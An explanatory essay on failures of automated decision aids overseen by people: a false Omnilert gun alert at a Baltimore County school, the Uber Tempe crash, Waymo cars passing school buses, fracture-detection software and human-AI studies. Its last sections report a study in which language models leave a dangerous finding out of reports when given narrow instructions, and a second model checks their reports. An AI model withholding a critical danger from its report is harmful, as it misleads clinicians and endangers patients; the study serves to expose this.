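The district published most of the timeline below. The dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
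| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

A school resource officer is a police officer assigned to a school. The three officials were the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police sergeant who works with the schools.

Omnilert's monitoring team had judged the same image differently. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held" because of the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. He added that it looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

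Even if the monitoring team was too cautious, passing on a doubtful image is reasonable when someone else will check it, because missing a real gun would be far worse than making the district's staff look at a picture. The staff rejected this image in two minutes, so the false alert had done almost no harm by 7:06 p.m.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner described them in detail.

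The principal, Kate Smith, opened the text alert, followed the link to the video and paused it to zoom in. Investigators thought that zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Smith said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

The design of the messages made this mistake easy. The cancellation came in a second text, and the first text still led to the video of a possible gunman. Someone who opened the first text and focused on the video could examine the alert carefully without learning that it had been cancelled. Displaying "cancelled" across the video would have made the mistake much harder.

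Training was also poor. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs, so investigators couldn't verify this. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says the inspector general found that Smith had received no training on Omnilert.

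The district seemed unsure of its procedure. Its spokeswoman first said Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer. Later that week, she clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security staff. Smith tried to contact safety staff at some point. If she tried them first and got no answer, turning to the officer was understandable, and the procedure needed a better fallback.

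Her doubts about the object also seem not to have reached the police. According to UA.News, her message said that it "might not" be a weapon, but the district's timeline records that the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Officers expecting an armed person will approach very differently from officers checking an unclear picture.

Unlike the Patriot crews, the people handling this alert had time to check it. Fifteen minutes passed between the cancellation and the dispatch, and ten members of the police department were on the list for both messages. A call from the precinct to any of them, or to the district's safety office, could have stopped the response. But the alert came after school hours, so the resource officer passed it to a local precinct, and nobody there seems to have checked whether it was still active.

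The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and the police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

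The changes to the messages are probably more valuable than the training. A principal may go months without an alert and forget what she learned, but an app that clearly shows an alert's status would still help her. Requiring dispatchers to confirm that an alert is still active would protect students even if everyone at the school had misread it.

The inspector general also found no bias in the software, reasoning that it focuses on a moving object and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group. Comparing false alerts across groups of students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the four students, who are all Black, had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so examining the software can't resolve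 it.

### What the students allege, and the replies

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, Smith, the executive director of school safety and several police officers. The claims include negligence, false arrest and unreasonable search. The students want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. No court has ruled on the claims.

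The students' complaint largely agrees with the inspector general about the sequence of events, but it puts more blame on individuals. It alleges that the three reviewers recognised the object as a bag of chips, and that Smith opened the original alert more than ten minutes later and sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. As WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* describes the students' account, she "overrode" the cancellation, whereas the inspector general reported that she failed to notice it.

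The right remedy depends on whether Smith knew about the cancellation. If she knew and went ahead, the district needs a clear rule about who may overrule its reviewers. If she didn't know, such a rule would have changed nothing, and the district needs to redesign the messages. It could sensibly do both without waiting for a court to decide which account is right.

The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If so, the police missed a last chance to notice the mistake, although Omnilert's team had looked at an image of the same scene and judged that it showed a possible gun. According to the complaint, officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but CBS News says that police detained all four and searched only one.

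The students were in serious danger even though nobody fired, because a frightened teenager might well have run. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the complaint, an officer told them, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

Omnilert's position has changed somewhat. In October 2025 the company expressed regret but said that its system had "operated as designed" and that the failure came later, in the handover between people (Underhill, *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun*, 2025). After the students sued, it apologised, said that the incident "should not have happened" and added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district declined to comment on the lawsuit but told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands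 by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

The superintendent at the time, Myriam Rogers, had also defended the software. "The program did what it was supposed to do," she said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, meaning it had raised an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the detector but a poor defence of the whole system, which also includes the rules about who receives an alert and what happens after someone cancels it. Omnilert designed the notifications and, according to the complaint, the district configured who received them, so both share some responsibility for how the alert reached Smith.

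### How often the alerts are wrong

The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Because guns in schools are rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alerts.

The students' lawyers turned this finding into the stronger claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, as reported in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But an alert can be correct without requiring police, such as when the software detects a school resource officer's holstered pistol. The share of false positives is therefore probably somewhat lower than the share of alerts that needed no police, though it could still be very high.

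One of the lawyers, Lon Engel, said there were 12 false positives a day across the county. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce about one false alert every two years. If each alert took two minutes to review, a day's false alerts would take less than half an hour, which is worthwhile if the system finds real guns.

The greater harm comes from the occasional false alert that gets past the reviewers or, as at Kenwood, is still acted on after they reject it. If the procedure failed this badly once in every 4,000 alerts, then at 12 alerts a day the district would expect an incident like Kenwood's every year or two. A stricter threshold would make such incidents rarer but would miss more guns, so fixing the cancellation procedure is the better remedy.

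Central reviewers who handle a dozen alerts a day soon learn that almost all of them are false. A principal who sees only her own school's alerts may get too few to learn this. She may also take the software's confidence score too literally. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, but the real chance of a gun must have been far smaller unless most of the district's other alerts had much lower ratings.

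Human reviewers also make mistakes. A few months after the Kenwood incident, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, a competing system, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun (Futurism, *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*). Human reviewers had approved the alert. Omnilert's monitoring team made much the same mistake at Kenwood, but the district had a second group of reviewers who caught it.

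### Antioch: a gun that the cameras didn't show

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, the same product raised no alert before a fatal school shooting. In January 2025 a gunman opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing one student and then himself. Nashville's school district had approved a $1 million contract with Omnilert and an installation company in 2023.

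Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun "was not visible" to the cameras because of the positions of the gunman and the weapon, and that the software had not failed to recognise it. A spokesperson for the school district said the system works, but not in every spot. A student whose arm was grazed by a bullet has sued Omnilert and the installer. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about such limits while advertising "unparalleled reliability" and the ability to detect a weapon "before a shot is fired".

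If Fraser is right, a better classifier or a lower threshold would have made no difference, because the problem was what the cameras could capture. A camera can't capture a pistol that is inside a bag, under a jacket or around a corner. The software also can't analyse footage from a camera that isn't connected to it, and published counts of connected cameras differ. Baltimore County's school district says Omnilert uses more than 7,000 cameras, while The Baltimore Banner, citing the inspector general, says it searches all 9,500. The system may have grown, or about a quarter of the cameras may have no gun detection.

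An operator watching for alerts can't tell whether there is no gun or the software has missed one. No alert appears if a gun is hidden, outside every camera's view, or scored just below the threshold. Software can report a dead camera as a fault because its picture is blank, but it can't detect a blind spot this way because the cameras around it are all working properly. Human review doesn't catch these misses either, since both groups of reviewers look only at images that the software has flagged.

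A simple calculation shows how much this can matter:

chance of an alert = chance that a connected camera sees the gun × chance that the software flags it when visible × chance that reviewers pass it on

Suppose the software flags 95% of visible guns and reviewers forward all of those alerts, but the gun is visible on camera before the first shot in only 40% of shootings. The system would then give advance warning of 38% of shootings, although its developer could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 95%. The absence of an alert may therefore be only weak evidence that a school is safe. Other kinds of sensor miss guns in other situations. A metal detector at the entrance, for example, can find a pistol in a bag but not one passed through a side window.

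There is little independent evidence on how accurate Omnilert is. The inspector general counted alerts that the system raised, not guns that it missed. The company claims that its software can distinguish guns from phones and hand tools, but there seems to be no public, independent test of its misses and false alerts like the one the National Physical Laboratory ran for police face search. Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said that the school district and police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. Without details of those cases, outsiders can't judge how much difference the system made.

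Accuracy also matters less if an alert arrives too late to help. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, said he had "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification", and suggested that the money could have paid for a counsellor instead. People nearby will call the police once shooting starts, so his objection is strong unless a camera detects the gun earlier. There seem to be no published figures on how often that happens.

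## Road vehicles that met a situation they were not built for

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its software tracked her throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over when the software failed, was looking down for most of that time.

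The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was driving itself around a fixed test route at about 44 mph. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

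### How the software classified her

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
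| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its class to predict where it would go. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

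When the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as a new object after each change and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane with the traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in the car's path.

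Software could have predicted the danger from her earlier positions by extending the line of her movement, without classifying her. The lane widths suggest that she walked about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds, or a little over 5 feet per second. With 3.9 seconds left, she had just entered the lane next to the car's. That lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at her pace she would reach the car's lane in about two and a half seconds, before the car had passed.

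The pedestrian might have died even if the software had classified her correctly, because it didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road unless they were near a crossing. It could predict a path across the road from her observed speed, but only while it consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

Classifying each case by where it began makes this a novel-target failure, although the situation was new only to the software. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings. Uber used motorised dummies to train drivers for this hazard but left it out of the software's predictions.

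### Why the car didn't brake

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for a second.

Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried about false alarms. Braking violently for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were in autonomous mode, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking.

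The one-second delay applied when preventing a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), or a faster build-up of braking force than Uber allowed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed only gently, because it would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

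The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the braking delay alone would probably have achieved little. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under Uber's limits at the time would have hit the pedestrian at 30–35 mph, because braking force could build up only gradually. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the prediction errors had already used up most of the time available.

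Volvo's own emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The companies said that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority.

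Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged a similar crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

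### What the safety driver was doing

The driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, against company rules. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

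The car's warning came too late for anyone to act on it. The software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed the alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not the changing labels the software was giving to an object ahead.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped before reaching the woman. That conclusion is probably right, but the margin is smaller than it sounds, because in those 1.9 seconds a driver had to notice her and realise that the car wasn't going to slow down. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which would have encouraged even a careful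 driver to wait.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let it run more cars. This removed a second person who could notice hazards and whose presence would have discouraged the other from watching television.

Uber supervisors rarely reviewed the footage from inside the cars, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

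### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against driver complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

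It is debatable whether the driver should come first among the causes. The same report concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber relied mainly on such monitoring to prevent a crash. But watching a programme is a more deliberate failure than the gradual loss of attention that affects even motivated people, and an ordinary lapse might have ended in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and applied the word "complacency" both to the driver and to Uber's removal of the second person. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

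Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber also suspended the driver after the crash, then laid her off after closing its Tempe operation in May 2018. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

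Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that Uber had fixed that fault, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, where there is more time to check a hazard.

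### A robotaxi that asked for help

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. If the software has low confidence about something, it can contact a human remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice while it continues to drive itself.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus picking up children on the opposite side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on this kind of road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account, but it establishes the main events.

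The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB hasn't said what the assistant could see, how long they took or why they answered as they did. If they were looking at a still picture, it might have caught the flashing lights while they were off. The question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. Someone who recognised the bus but couldn't make out its signals might have answered "No" when the accurate answer was "I can't tell".

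This reverses the usual pattern of automation bias. The car had correctly stopped, and a person's wrong answer led it to start moving again. A safer rule would keep the car still as long as its own cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replied. A car would sometimes be left waiting for a bus with a faulty arm, but a delay is much less serious than the risk of hitting a child.

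The wrong answer doesn't explain all the Austin cases. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about a software defect that sometimes made cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet by 17 November 2025, about two months before the January incident.

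Violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them since the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB had opened an investigation into another case, from 25 March. In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the defect, and said that most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the regulator is counting the same kind of incident as the January figures, many more must have happened since then.

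Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who it says had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. The five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January give the comparison some support. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says only that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week across the country, which is too vague to give a rate for Austin.

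The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incidents. Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Watching all the time or answering when asked

A safety driver can see the whole scene and can, in principle, catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected, but has to keep watching through hours in which nothing goes wrong. A remote assistant only has to pay attention when the software sends a question, but depends on the view the car provides and on the software to detect that it needs help.

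Uber's software might never have requested human help. It kept changing its label for the woman, which anyone reading the data would take as a sign that it couldn't identify her, but it planned the car's path as if each label were correct. A developer could make the car slow down when an object's label keeps changing, even if none of the labels suggests danger.

Asking a remote assistant for help also takes time. The Waymo car had already stopped, so it could wait for an answer. The Uber car was travelling at about 65 feet a second and, to stop in time, would have had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of first detecting the woman. A remote assistant could hardly have received the question, understood the scene and replied that quickly. At such speeds, a car has to slow down before requesting help.

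Stopping whenever the software is uncertain causes its own problems. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the dead traffic lights confused their software. Such an event could also make many cars request help at once, so a company with enough assistants for a normal day might not be able to answer them all.

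A trained safety driver in the Austin car would have been looking at the bus directly, in clear daylight, and would probably have kept the car where it was. She would also have had a chance to stop a car that set off again without contacting a remote assistant, who can't intervene unless contacted. But putting a person in every car would defeat much of the purpose of a driverless taxi, and that person would face the same long periods of monitoring as the driver in Tempe.

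Companies can also keep cars away from situations the software can't handle. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the NHTSA notice. Another NHTSA notice describes cars that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. While it worked on permanent fixes, Waymo tightened its weather limits in the first case and restricted motorway driving in the second. These restrictions don't rely on anyone noticing a hazard in time, but a company can impose them only for situations it already knows about.

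## Harder tasks and findings the AI was not asked about

A decision aid can be inadequate for a task even when nothing as unfamiliar as a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across a dark road appears. The task may become harder than the version developers tested the aid on, making its advice wrong more often. Or the aid may do its job well, but something important may appear that nobody asked it to look for.

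### When the same job gets harder

The difficulty of detecting fractures depends on the bone. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed studies of software that looks for fractures on X-rays. The software's sensitivity was typically in the high 80s or low 90s percent for hips. For necks, it was lower and less consistent than that of senior radiologists. A hospital that had tried the software only on hips would therefore know little about how it performs on necks. Inexperienced readers gain the most from the software overall, but they are probably also the least able to notice where it performs poorly.

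People are usually less accurate on harder tasks too, so they are worse at checking the AI when it makes more mistakes. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied people working with language models on two computer security tasks. In the easier task, 34 people from varied backgrounds decided whether emails were phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal information). In the harder one, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity examined network traffic records for signs of an intrusion. None of them were professional security analysts. Each participant judged half the cases alone and half with a chatbot they could question.

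| | Phishing emails found | "Phishing" verdicts that were correct | Intrusions found | "Intrusion" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| People alone | 91% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| People with AI | 94% | 77% | 75% | 78% |

On a score that combines both measures, people with AI did better in both tasks than either people or the AI alone, which was never true of the physicians with the failing heart-sound classifier. But each person judged only three emails and two traffic samples with help, so the phishing improvements of three or four percentage points could easily be due to chance. If each participant saw one intrusion in each half, as the design implies, the rise from 59% to 75% means the whole group found about four more intrusions. Everyone also did the intrusion task alone first, so practice could explain some of that rise.

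The chatbot's replies were less reliable on intrusions, the harder task. For phishing, 79% were right, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong. For intrusions, 56% were right, 31% were inconclusive and 13% were wrong.

Participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases, or about 3% and 10% of the cases they judged with the AI's help. They corrected their own mistakes by following the AI in 14 cases in each task, or about 14% and 29%. Following the AI therefore both helped and hurt more often per case on the intrusion task, which was harder, and it helped more often than it hurt.

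About half of the AI's phishing replies gave a definite verdict, and participants' odds of following the advice were nearly five times as high when a reply did so. They tended to follow confident replies even when the replies were wrong, and sometimes ignored correct advice that sounded tentative. One participant, who wasn't a phishing expert, wrote that the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)". Another rejected the AI's verdict that a traffic sample was normal because the same reply had listed some suspicious values. Evidently, an explanation can help people catch a mistake if it includes evidence they can compare with the verdict.

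The comparison between tasks can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the participants and the AI models also differed. The phishing group used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion group used GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on both tasks.

### A recommender that failed in certain weather

An aid that fails on hard cases is less dangerous if users know which cases are hard. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested whether information about the surroundings would help people tell when to reject an AI's advice.

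Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who had to approve or abort the landing of a probe. They studied six charts of the planned descent, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some were also given context beforehand about the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Part of this group had to answer questions about the context, to make sure they had taken it in.

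In the first phase, 90 people each judged ten landings, and the AI was right in all of them. In the second, with another 90 people, the AI was right in 60% of landings and failed under a weather condition that the researchers hadn't disclosed.

Context significantly reduced how often people in the second phase ended up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. It had no significant effect on overall agreement, as we would expect if it made people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. But even the people with the most context accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. They had all made their own decision first, so cognitive forcing again gave only partial protection.

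It is less clear that participants learned to recognize when the AI would fail. They may have noticed that its advice was bad in certain weather, or judged each landing better because they knew about the dust storms. The researchers didn't ask them to name the condition. People with context also saw the AI's separate verdict on whether conditions were safe, which the researchers had made always correct, so some of the benefit may have come from that verdict.

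Context helped, but people who had it reported more effort and mental demand. The researchers designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them, but in real work the operator may not know which feature of the surroundings matters, or may have no information about it.

### Findings outside the question

An aid can also fail its user while answering the question correctly. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, composed 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule, which is a small spot that may or may not be cancer, and a dangerous finding such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung can stop the heart from filling. Four language models received each description with three different instructions:

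- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.
- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The strict instruction asked for the nodule only and told the model not to mention anything else.

The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when given the open instruction. The table shows how often they left it out under the other two instructions. The last two columns come from a separate test that used chest images with a yellow star pasted onto the lung.

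| Model | Dangerous finding omitted, focused | Dangerous finding omitted, strict | Star omitted when counting ribs | Star omitted when describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 100% | 46% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 50% | 21% |

The strict result is the least informative, because the models followed their instructions exactly. The focused result is more worrying, since a doctor could easily ask for a detailed work-up of a nodule without wanting the AI to leave out a collapsed lung.

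The 92% is probably somewhat too high because the judges, also language models, read only the first 1,500 characters of each response. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole responses, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini omitted the finding about 80% of the time. The two models completed the nodule work-up in about 90% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of the work-up alone.

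Three flagship models then read 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every usable response to the focused and strict instructions. Many of its responses were empty, however, leaving only nine comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the finding 91–100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 4–17%. Opus still reported it in 96% of cases when the instruction forbade any mention of other findings or safety concerns, so narrow instructions don't make the omissions unavoidable. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models, but the experiments didn't test this.

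Answer length also seemed to matter. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models gave very short answers that almost never included the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers were longer, and Haiku reported the finding 88% of the time, but the two OpenAI models still left it out. The models were also less likely to omit a danger when it was more obvious. In 36 driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road, the four original models omitted the hazard in 3–42% of cases when asked to report on the vehicle ahead.

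### How similar is this to human inattention?

People also miss things they aren't looking for, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known medical example, in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five such radiology studies, and in some the unexpected object was clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. Shin also cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

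Shin compares the radiologists' 83% miss rate with the 46–100% of rib-counting trials in which the models omitted the star. The failures are similar, but the percentages aren't comparable because the objects and tasks were different. The models were also told that the images were synthetic research material, which gave them less reason to mention a star.

The causes probably differ too. The radiologists apparently weren't aware of the gorilla, whereas a model may process a finding but leave it out of its answer. One of Opus's replies, for instance, mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". This affects the remedy. A broader instruction restored nearly all the models' missing findings, but people who know about the gorilla experiment still miss other unexpected events.

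A second model can also check the first one's report. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions along with GPT-4o mini's reports and asked it to flag any critical omission. It caught all 24 omissions, but it also raised false alerts on three of 24 descriptions without such a danger. Suppose 1% of scans contain a dangerous finding that the first model omits. At these rates, the second model would raise ten correct alerts and about 124 false ones in 1,000 scans, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because 24 descriptions are too few to measure the false-alert rate precisely.

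### What Shin measured and what remains an inference

Shin measured what the models wrote. For a patient to be harmed, a clinician would also have to rely on the AI's report, miss the finding in the scan, and therefore treat the patient too late. No clinicians or patients took part, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen. Other studies support the second step, since they found that people often miss targets that software leaves unmarked, but they used different tools and tasks.

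Even the omissions are less certain for real scans. In the main test, the dangerous finding was already written down, so the models didn't have to detect it. In Shin's small pilot with real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when counting ribs. But the pilot couldn't give a reliable omission rate, because the judges disagreed too often about the real findings and the models refused too many requests.

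### A fracture reader with a lung nodule in view

Suppose a 60-year-old man falls off a ladder and goes to an urgent care centre with a sore chest. His X-ray shows no broken ribs, but there is a 1 cm nodule in his right lung that could be an early cancer. The centre uses AI to look for fractures.

A fracture tool without a nodule category can't report a nodule, however clearly it shows on the X-ray, and unlike with GPT-4o, a broader instruction wouldn't help. A tool with that category reports a nodule only if the nodule scores above the tool's threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, assessed five fracture tools. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), two of them, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert, also detect lung nodules. The guidance lists no such function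 for BoneView, RBfracture or qMSK.

The trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes how RBfracture draws boxes around suspicious areas and shows them alongside the original X-ray in the hospital's usual image viewer. A tool that also detects nodules would have to label those boxes "nodule". Otherwise the reader might take the box for a suspected fracture, see an intact rib and dismiss it, much as people dismissed misplaced boxes on chocolate bars. A tool that doesn't detect nodules should display something like "no fracture found, lungs not assessed", because "normal" would be misleading.

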